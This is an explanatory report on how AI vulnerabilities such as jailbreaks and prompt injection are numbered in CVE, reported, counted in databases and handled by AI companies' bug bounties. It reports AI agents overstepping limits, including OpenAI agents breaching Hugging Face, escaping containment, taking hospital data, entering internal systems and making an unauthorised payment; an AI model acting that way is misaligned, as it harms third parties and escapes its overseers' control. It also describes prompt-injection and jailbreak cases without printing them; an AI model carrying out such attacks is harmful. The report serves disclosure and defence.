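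By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products, covering issues including unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and there was broad support for adding case studies to the CVE website. The programme does not appear to have published a final version.

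In 2026 the CVE Program gave much of its attention to using AI to find bugs. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities that their models discover in other people's software, under conditions that include human validation. The pilot does not cover flaws in the models themselves. The closest thing to a rule for those flaws is an early conclusion of the AI Working Group, reported by Keller, that a prompt injection generally gets no number if it merely evades detection but can get one if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data.

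Model makers decide many cases themselves. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, and directs people to separate channels for them. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to problems on its own servers. Keller cites seven ChatGPT issues that could leak personal data as examples of AI behaviour that doesn't fit CVE. But because ChatGPT is a hosted service, OpenAI probably wouldn't have given them numbers even if they had been ordinary bugs.

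### What already has a number

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used several AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI". One agent proposed a classification and another criticised it. He then matched the adversarial records to a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

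About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these, 1.05% of the total, were traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI depends on. The other third, 0.52% of the total or around 670 records, made up the adversarial group, with more of them from 2024 onwards. Some categories in the taxonomy had little coverage.

With shares this small, even rare mistakes by the classifier matter. If it misclassified one in 200 unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false entries to that group. The results also can't show whether NVIDIA is right about where the vulnerabilities are. If numbering authorities mostly decline to number flaws in models, few such flaws will appear in the CVE list, however many exist. Maugeri recommends writing more detailed CVE records and adding other sources, such as the full text of advisories.

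### Unsafe loading and a named product

Unsafe model loading fits the rules well. CVE-2025-32434 affected a specific range of versions of one product, PyTorch. Engineers could fix the later vulnerability in the same protection separately from the first, so a second identifier was appropriate.

Other programs that load models unsafely get their own records. CERT/CC has a separate note for several loading vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning, a companion library to PyTorch, in version 2.4.0 and earlier. Under the rule on borrowed functions, these programs should not share one number for pickle, because pickle can be used securely by opening only files from trusted sources. Each program that uses it insecurely therefore has its own vulnerability. A hostile model file must not get a number if it is general-purpose malicious code, but it may if it is a tampered copy of a legitimate model.

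A prompt injection flaw can also receive a CVE identifier, provided the record is about a product. The software company GitLab assigned CVE-2024-3303 to a flaw in its code management platform that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a confidential entry in a project's task list. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the record, which lists the affected versions as 16.0 and later before 17.6.5, 17.7 and later before 17.7.4, and 17.8 and later before 17.8.2. Versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 contain the fix. A finder reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty. GitLab reserved the number in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025, with a severity of 6.4 out of 10.

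A customer can act on this record by checking their version and upgrading, without knowing anything about language models. The flaw clearly put confidentiality at risk, and the product's maker accepted responsibility. But the record doesn't name the model involved. If the same version of a product can run with different models, the version number may not be enough to tell who is affected. Another record in the same class, for the programming tool Windsurf, specifies the mode and the model (SWE-1) as well as the version (1.10.7).

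The GitLab number also doesn't mean that engineers removed the cause of prompt injection from the model, since they may have limited what the model could read or where it could send text. If someone later found another wording that extracted the same private data, the rules would let the authority treat it as a remnant of the old vulnerability or as a new one.

### One jailbreak, three developers

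Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on hosted models from three developers. The first decision is whether it counts as a vulnerability. A classifier that screens requests is an imperfect detection technique, so bypassing it would normally not qualify for an identifier. One exception is when a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, and someone could argue that a universal jailbreak shows this. That argument seems too strong if the safeguard still stops nearly everything else and the developer can block the jailbreak within days. It is more plausible if close variants keep working after every fix.

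Developers that are numbering authorities would decide first whether to assign an identifier. OpenAI is one, and Anthropic became one in July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. OpenAI has already announced that jailbreaks are outside its policy. If a jailbreak is already public, though, the rules then require a Root to decide whether there is a vulnerability. If the Root can't reach a clear decision, the general advice to err on the side of assignment would favour assigning a number.

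If the jailbreak qualifies, it could get one identifier or three, one for each developer's model. The rules favor three, because the developers presumably share no code and each has to make its own repair. If two of them fixed their models and the third did nothing, a single record would be only partly fixed, and readers would have to open it to find out which model was still vulnerable. The argument for one identifier is that the three models learned similar gaps from similar training, which is a little like relying on the same insecure specification, although nobody wrote such a specification.

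CERT/CC has faced this choice in its own notes, which are separate from CVE. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two jailbreaks and several services under one identifier, VU#667211. Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published a separate note on a jailbreak in ChatGPT-4o alone. A joint note is a sensible way to warn many companies at once, but a poor way to track repairs. One note could describe the jailbreak, and each developer's model could have its own CVE number linked to that note. Numbering authorities are already supposed to explain how related CVE numbers are connected when this is useful.

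Stating the affected versions would be harder. A developer can keep the same public name for a model while changing its weights, its hidden instructions or the classifier in front of it, and any of these changes could stop the jailbreak or let it through again. Since the rules accept dates as well as versions, a record could list the service as affected between two dates. The record would be more useful if it also gave the model's exact release, the active safeguards and the share of attempts that succeeded. If a developer hasn't tested its model, the model's status could be listed as "unknown", which the rules allow for a reasonable time. If one developer had also released its weights for others to run, a joint record could not carry the tag for hosted services, but separate records could carry it where it applied.

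The hardest decision is whether a reworded prompt counts as a new flaw. Suppose that, in 100 tries each, the original wording succeeds 60 times and a variant 50 times. If the original succeeds once and the variant twice after the developer's repair, it makes sense to treat them as one flaw, because one repair dealt with both. If the variant still succeeds 45 times, the two look independently fixable, which suggests counting them separately. But a repair that blocks only the reported wording would make almost every variant look like a separate flaw, while broader retraining might have stopped them all. Two developers facing the same jailbreak could therefore count different numbers of flaws, depending on how thorough their repairs were.

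The reporter and developer could reduce this problem by agreeing before the repair on a set of variants that use the same technique. The flaw would stay open until the success rate across the set fell below a stated level. A later variant of that technique that also worked on the old model would count as part of the original flaw, which the developer had not fully fixed. A variant that worked only on the new model would get a new identifier, because the update had introduced it. Testers would need access to the old model to check this.

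Assigning identifiers to jailbreak techniques would require agreement on what counts as one technique. Many universal jailbreaks combine a few simple methods. If blocking one method disables every combination that uses it, the method is the better unit to number. Counting combinations could give hundreds of flaws, while counting methods might give only a handful.

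## Flaw reports and databases, and what their counts mean

People can count only the AI flaws that somebody has reported, whatever rule they use to tell one flaw from another. The totals in a flaw database therefore depend on how easy reporting is, how much detail the reports contain and whether anyone checks them.

### What a useful report contains

A developer's staff usually have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it, and they can't do that from a report that a chatbot "gave dangerous advice". Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions and has modes such as extended thinking. People use it on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface (API) or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor.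 Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but leave the other details to a free-text box or omit them.

The access route matters because a company that builds a product on someone else's model often adds its own hidden instructions and filters. A failure in Cursor may not occur on Anthropic's website, and Cursor's maker, rather than Anthropic, may have to fix it. If the reporter can't see a hosted model's version, the developer can look it up from the date and time of the conversation. Settings can change how often a failure appears. Location matters mainly for legal reasons. Some developers wanted to know the reporter's country because of their obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act.

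If a report leaves out the number of tries, staff can't tell an occasional failure from a constant one. With 3 failures in 10 tries, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). With 30 failures in 100 tries, the range narrows to 21% to 40%. If staff then see no failures in 20 tries of their own, they have good reason to think their setup differs from the reporter's. At the DEF CON security conference in 2024, participants in one event had to submit statistically valid reports on a model, and an independent panel settled disputes about them.

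The best evidence is a full transcript with a session identifier, which lets the developer look up the conversation in its own logs to check that it took place and see the exact settings. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted suggested that reporters also describe the behaviour they expected, because staff have no complete specification to check the output against.

Finally, staff need to know whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, because a method circulating on social media is more urgent than one known to a single researcher. Recipients of reports called this information critical for setting priorities. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only CERT/CC's and Google's collected it.

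### Twelve reporting systems

Developers run four of the 12 systems: one at Anthropic, one at Google and two at OpenAI. Security bodies run three, and the rest belong to incident databases, a bug bounty platform and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The researchers looked at most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

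The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports, 9 offered a way to make reports public, and 8 had a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. Each developer's form accepted reports only about that developer's own systems. The reporting systems also categorised harms differently, so nobody can simply add up their totals by type.

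A longer form does not always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's 7-field form for security researchers covered 11 of the kinds the study looked for, while its 12-to-15-field form for reporting content covered 8. The 53-field form, for MITRE's ATLAS project, covered 19. Each extra field probably reduces the number of reports, since busy people give up on long forms.

Many AI researchers didn't know these channels existed, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model might have the same flaw. Someone who finds a transferable jailbreak must therefore fill in several forms that ask for much the same information. If they stop after the first, the other developers may never hear of it.

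Among the 49 experts the team consulted in the summer of 2025, people who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted detail. The largest group was academics, with 14 people, followed by staff of AI developers, with 9. Most of their organisations were North American or European. The list of experts has no category for ordinary users, although the team wanted its tool to work for them too.

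### One report for many recipients

That tool, FLARE-AI, is an open-source reporting form. Reporters begin with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers sort the report into one of four kinds (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which further questions appear. A report about a chatbot that recommends forbidden drug doses would presumably start as a hazard and become an incident once a patient was harmed. Answering yes to the third question stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database had such guidance built in.

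The tool requires six fields, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30. It produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that attaches a defined label to each piece of information so that other software can process it. The reporter can download the file and handle it privately, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. When the reporter names a model, the tool suggests its developer and other relevant recipients. It can also convert the report into the formats that CERT/CC and some databases use.

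A machine-readable report can still be wrong. The sample report in Longpre and colleagues' paper describes how a researcher extracted part of a model's weights. It lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, but its description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. It also classifies the finding as having caused real-world harm, although it describes an experiment. The sample is only an illustration, but if people who designed the categories can fill them in this loosely, the public probably will too.

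FLARE-AI could make counting harder as well as easier. It gives each report its own identifier, so two people who report the same flaw produce two identifiers. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested using software to compare the reports' meaning. Sending one report to five databases could also create five entries, and anyone adding up the databases' totals would count the flaw five times unless each database kept the original identifier.

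Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster handling or better coordination. So far, security researchers have used prototypes to report flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the confusing terms and missing "unknown" options that this exposed. The tool does not prepare filings for regulators. The paper also describes functions for retrieving past reports and passing on status updates. These would require somebody to store the reports, but the paper says that FLARE-AI keeps no central store, so it is unclear how the functions would work.

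### What one database entry stands for

Longpre and colleagues compared the databases' scope, their forms and how they share reports, but not whether anyone verifies submissions. Verification matters more for interpreting a count than most of the features they compared, because the evidence behind entries varies a great deal.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects cases that users submit and sorts them under security, ethics and performance. The AI Incident Database gathers events reported in the news. A journalist has usually done some checking on these, but the database misses events the press doesn't cover. ATLAS focuses on attacks against AI systems and the tactics used in them. Mozilla's 0DIN is a bug bounty for AI that also connects researchers with the affected companies. A programme that pays for reports has a financial reason to test them before paying, but it also attracts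 people who submit whatever might earn a reward.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor works from news articles, and an AI system writes both the summary of each event and the explanation of why it counts. One entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), covers a warning, which the monitor labels a "hazard" instead of an "incident" because no harm had occurred. Another entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), covers several actual breaches, at companies including Hugging Face and Modal. In a total of all entries, the warning and the series of breaches would each count as one.

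| Database | One entry stands for | Who can add one | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | A vulnerability or hazard in any developer's system | Anyone, through a form | The submitter's account |
| AI Incident Database | An incident, vulnerability or hazard, usually from the news | Anyone, even anonymously | Published reports; the database derives some details after submission |
| MITRE ATLAS | An incident, typically an attack on an AI system | Anyone willing to complete 15 compulsory fields | The submitter's detailed account |
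| OECD monitor | A harmful event, a group of events or a credible warning | Nobody outside; the OECD has no public form yet | News articles, with a summary and label written by AI |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | A flaw that a researcher has reported, often for a reward | Researchers | The submitter's report, which 0DIN has reason to test before paying |

OpenAI's CVE policy excludes model behaviour, so the CVE list would probably contain none of the OpenAI agents' misbehaviour unless the agents had exploited a vulnerability in somebody's product. The same events could therefore produce zero, one or many entries, depending on the database.

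### OpenAI's 19 published cases

Developers know about many events that never reach the news, so their own disclosures can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI set up a page for such cases after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. A month later, the page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

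In all 19 cases, a model failed to follow instructions or did something its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. OpenAI rated two of the four cases added in October as critical. In one, a model under internal testing downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In the other, a model that was supposed to look up public data got into internal systems. Another case involved an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet. These reports are much more detailed than a typical database entry, and OpenAI described some of the changes it made in response.

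The number 19 is hard to interpret because OpenAI decides what to include. Before it had a framework, it left out an incident in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out similar cases is a reasonable way to choose instructive examples, but it means the list can't show how often a failure happens, because common failures are the most likely to resemble earlier ones. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers had identified at least 12 further websites that the agents had reached.

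The dates are also misleading, because OpenAI often finds cases late. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June. The problem may have peaked then, since OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, but late discovery could produce the same pattern. The four cases OpenAI added in October all dated from June, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. If discovery commonly takes two or three months, many cases from August onwards would not yet have been on the page in mid-October. Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent deaths, and they use past reporting delays to estimate how many have not yet been reported. Outsiders could do this for AI if developers published when each event happened and when it was discovered.

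OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. Better monitoring should find more cases even if the models behave no worse, so a higher count next year could mean that monitoring has improved.

Comparing developers by such numbers is even less reliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that draws on public documents and on an assessment of AI companies in early 2026, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the long documents it publishes with new models, and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic has seven times as many because it published more incidents in enough detail to use, so the counts don't show that its agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's. A developer that published nothing would have no incidents in this count.

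Mandatory reporting doesn't necessarily solve this. Under the EU's code for AI developers, companies report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The wiki case also wouldn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, because it caused no clear security breach or measurable harm.

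### Rising totals in software

Software security has had public vulnerability counts for much longer, and people still misread them. Submissions to the CVE system rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the standards institute that runs the NVD. In the first three months of 2026, they were almost a third higher than a year before. These increases do not mean that software became more dangerous at the same rate.

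At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Gamblin attributed part of the growth to more organisations identifying and reporting vulnerabilities, including some that might previously have gone unrecorded. He argued that only a small share of published CVEs need urgent action, so people should pay more attention to exploitation and repair than to the total. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use.

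AI tools have made vulnerabilities easier to find, and some survey participants reported receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Those figures come from free-text answers by people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated the survey as a trial. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security counted the CVE records each numbering authority published. He saw signs of recent growth but warned that discoveries don't automatically become CVEs, because people still have to review them. A bottleneck in that review could keep the published total flat while the number of known but unpublished vulnerabilities rose sharply.

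The NVD has hit such a bottleneck. It added its usual details to almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* quotes NVD computer scientist Harold Booth: "Our ability to keep up is just not there". Since 15 April 2026 the NVD has given priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). It still lists the rest, but with the lowest priority. The NVD also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one.

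These are sensible ways to save effort, but they make statistics from before and after the change hard to compare. The number of vulnerabilities that the NVD itself rated critical would probably drop after April 2026 because of the new policy, regardless of any change in software security. The average severity of the fully described entries could rise at the same time, since the NVD now concentrates on the more worrying ones. Analysts studying trends need to treat April 2026 as a break in the series, and they will need to do the same when any AI database changes its admission rules.

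### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

Some of the growth comes from fabricated reports. In July 2026 a new GitHub account published 55 security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. The software company JFrog investigated and concluded that 54 of the 55 were fabricated (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*). The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

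JFrog's staff checked six of the SQLite advisories closely. They downloaded the versions the advisories named, compared the claims with the source code, and ran the supplied demonstrations in an isolated environment, where none caused a crash. One advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines, and others named functions that didn't exist in the version concerned. One described a fix in a file that had not changed between the two releases. An AI-text detector also flagged the advisories as machine-written, but such detectors make mistakes, and the missing code is much stronger evidence.

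Three of the six had severity scores between 9.1 and 9.8. Red Hat at first gave one of them, a bug that didn't exist, the maximum score of 10, then lowered it to 7.6 by the next day. Berger blames a system in which no step requires anyone to reproduce the reported problem. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its findings (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*). If so, it corrected the record quickly once someone had checked the reports, but it may also have rejected the one real bug.

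Invented flaws would be harder to expose in a trained model. Anyone with SQLite's source code can see that line 3555 doesn't exist, but there is no equivalent check for a fabricated chatbot transcript. If a hundred tries fail to reproduce the supposed flaw, it may be rare, or the developer may have changed the model since. The developer could search its logs for the conversation, but outsiders would have to trust what it reported. To get reliable counts, the people running an AI flaw database should therefore require a stated number of tries and have somebody independent repeat them, at least for serious claims. A tool that sends one report to dozens of recipients makes these checks more valuable, because a false report would reach all of them.

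### More informative ratios

Most totals are more useful when divided by a relevant quantity, which for incidents is the amount of use. If a developer's agents carry out a million tasks in one quarter and two million in the next, and serious incidents rise from 10 to 15, the total has gone up by half but the rate has fallen by a quarter, from 10 to 7.5 per million tasks. Both numbers matter, since the public experiences all 15 incidents and the rate shows whether the agents have become more reliable. Only the developer knows how many tasks its agents perform, so outsiders can't work out this rate for OpenAI's 19 cases. It would help if developers published even a rough range for the number of tasks, along with the share that their monitoring covered.

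The share of reports that recipients confirm after testing shows how much of a rising total is noise. In JFrog's batch, the share was 1 in 55. But a developer can raise its own share by discouraging doubtful reports or rejecting awkward ones, so the share should come with the number of reports received and the reasons for rejection.

Duplicate reports can also help to estimate how many flaws nobody has found, although participants at the July forum complained about the time wasted when companies receive outside reports of vulnerabilities they have already found themselves. If two teams search the same model independently and find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, a rough estimate of the total number of flaws is *a* × *b* / *m*. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

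If one team finds 20 flaws and the other 30, with 10 in common, the estimate is 60 flaws, of which the teams have found 40. If they have only 2 in common, the estimate rises to 300, of which they have found 48. The teams found similar totals in both cases, but the model probably has far more undiscovered flaws in the second. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The formula also requires the teams to agree on what counts as the same flaw.

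The share of known flaws that have led to an incident may help people set priorities, but it is a poor measure of safety over time. If numbering authorities start recording thousands of minor bugs, the share falls even though attackers do just as much damage as before. Dividing the number of flaws that have led to incidents by the amount of use avoids that problem. Calculating this rate requires each incident record to list the flaw involved, using an identifier shared with the flaw database.

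## Bug bounties and reporting channels run by AI companies

A company that pays for reports of flaws has to decide which flaws qualify, who may look for them and when the finders may publish. AI companies mostly pay for ordinary security holes, as software companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for jailbreaks, but mainly through private programmes that require secrecy from participants.

### From a finding to a payment

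In May 2026, Anthropic moved its vulnerability reporting to a public, paid programme on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. It closed its older, unpaid programme to new reports on the same day (Anthropic, 2026).

A finder first has to check whether the program covers the flaw. Anthropic pays for reports of vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and gives a separate email address for reporting them. The finder submits one vulnerability per report, with steps to reproduce it and a working demonstration. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days. It pays nothing if its staff can't reproduce the problem from the report, and it may reject theoretical reports from AI or automated scanners.

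Anthropic alone decides whether a vulnerability exists. It pays only the first person to report it, and it pays a single bounty for vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. These rules also affect how reports are recorded. For example, Anthropic is reworking how Claude Code, its programming tool, asks permission before running commands. Until then, it will probably close new reports of ways around that permission as duplicates if the rework would fix them. A researcher could therefore report a bypass that nobody had reported before and have it recorded as a duplicate.

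A valid report doesn't always lead to a fix. If Anthropic instead describes the risk in its documentation, it may pay the finder $100.

Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else about a vulnerability. Its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Researchers can still report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services.

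### What AI vendors accept

Many AI companies have no such process. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched three bounty platforms, the standard files where websites list security contacts, each company's site and the wider web.

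Of the vendors studied, 96 (36%) had no public reporting channel, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 8% of companies that make models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split these policies into 422 passages and sorted the passages by topic. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and mostly agreed, and one then sorted the rest. The team also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

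| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but one in seven is 14%, which is also the figure in its conclusion.

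The 71% for prompt injection is a share of the 14 mentions of prompt injection, not of the 48 policies that mention AI, most of which took no position on it. The counts are so small that if two of the vendors that exclude jailbreaks started to allow them, the share accepting them would rise from 27% to 45%.

A vendor may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI flaws. Vendors most readily accept reports that describe a flaw's consequences. A finder who shows that a prompt injection exposes customer files is more likely to have the report accepted than one who reports only that the model followed hidden instructions.

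The policies also poorly match the harms reported in the news. Piao and colleagues compared them with 320 incidents involving these vendors from the AI Incident Database. Toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of the incidents, but only a minority of vendors explicitly accepted reports about harmful output. The press probably covers offensive chatbots more than data leaks, so the gap between the policies and actual harms may be smaller.

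These policies change quickly. The researchers used archived pages and platform records to trace 205 AI-related changes from 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty, to August 2025. More than 15 companies made changes in the first eight months of 2025. Since then, Anthropic has opened its paid public bounty and a separate channel for some jailbreaks, and OpenAI now runs a safety bounty alongside its security bounty. But both companies' general programmes still exclude jailbreaks, so the study's main finding about jailbreaks seems to hold for the largest developers.

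### Programmes at five developers

Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through a series of private programmes. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a higher maximum of $25,000. Participants tested unreleased classifiers that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic limited the programme to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. That round closed within days, on 18 May, and participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

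OpenAI's private campaigns are similar. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI testing, security, or chemical and biological risk to apply. Participants had to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

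Outside these campaigns, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty. It may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if it can take discrete steps to fix them.

After the US government intervened over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programme pays nothing but lets anyone submit without an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

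Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. Google relies instead on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. Neither tool has a place to describe a jailbreak method, and the thumbs-down produces no acknowledgement. Google's exclusion covers jailbreaks and other content problems but not every kind of misuse, because it has a separate reward programme for abuse of its products. xAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address.

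| Route for reporting a jailbreak | Who can use it | Reward | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounties | Invited researchers | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 biology campaign | Invited researchers | $25,000 or $10,000, with smaller awards possible | Restricted by an NDA |
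| Google's feedback tools | Any user | None | No NDA to sign |
| Meta's bounty | Nobody, since it excludes jailbreaks | None | Not applicable |
| xAI's safety email address | Anyone | None | No NDA to sign |

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on all five companies' models would therefore face very different terms at each company. If the jailbreak concerned biological weapons, they might have to choose between signing an NDA with one developer and staying free to warn the others.

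### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues also collected vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable security impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited problems reproducing the flaws, four cited low risk, and two cited the difficulty of patching.

Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who wrote it. This is a good reason for a bug bounty to exclude jailbreaks that make a chatbot swear, but a poor reason to exclude ones that help people build weapons, because the victims would be outside the session.

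Meta excludes issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", but it could set a minimum success rate instead. OpenAI has argued that problems with model behaviour are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. That is often true of hallucinations but less true of jailbreaks, which developers can usually block for a time.

A more practical worry is that companies could receive too many reports. Almost anyone can produce a chatbot transcript that looks bad, and staff have to read each report before they can reject it. A company that paid for every jailbreak would probably receive thousands of variants of a few methods. This is a reason to limit a bounty to a narrow scope, such as universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that such programmes are possible.

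### The dispute over confidentiality

Companies have a strong reason to ask for some secrecy, because a universal jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous as soon as it is public and the developer needs time to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to how long the agreements last and how much they cover. Anthropic's private programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers all findings. Neither clearly allows a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

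Anthropic and OpenAI could reply that a jailbreak one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. That is a reason to keep the exact prompt from the public, but it is also a reason to tell the other developer quickly, which a broad NDA discourages.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower confidentiality agreement. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period ends. They could also notify governments and other affected developers. This would preserve most of the safety benefit of secrecy, but the company would lose some control over its reputation, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe the current agreements mainly protect.

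Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticise the companies for judging submissions themselves, often by criteria that participants can't see. A developer that advertises its model's resistance to jailbreaks has an interest in deciding that a submission doesn't count. They want developers to publish the criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer run, they would like a shared clearinghouse to receive and grade reports.

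The non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) may be putting off some capable people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in the subject of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty but thought that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. Other commenters complained that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report what they found. A few forum comments can't show how many researchers stay away. OpenAI could help answer this by publishing how many people it invited and how many declined.

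Companies that don't require an NDA don't necessarily handle reports better. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Someone at xAI may have read the email and fixed the problem without answering. But Barton-Cooper had no way of knowing, so he couldn't tell whether it was safe to publish anything or whether he should try to reach someone else. This is one side's account of a single case, but the report was among the most serious kinds a developer could receive.

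Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, before backing away from it. No direct evidence shows that liability explains xAI's silence. Ignoring a report would also be legally risky, because the sender still has a copy of the email.

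### Paying hackers to test OLMo

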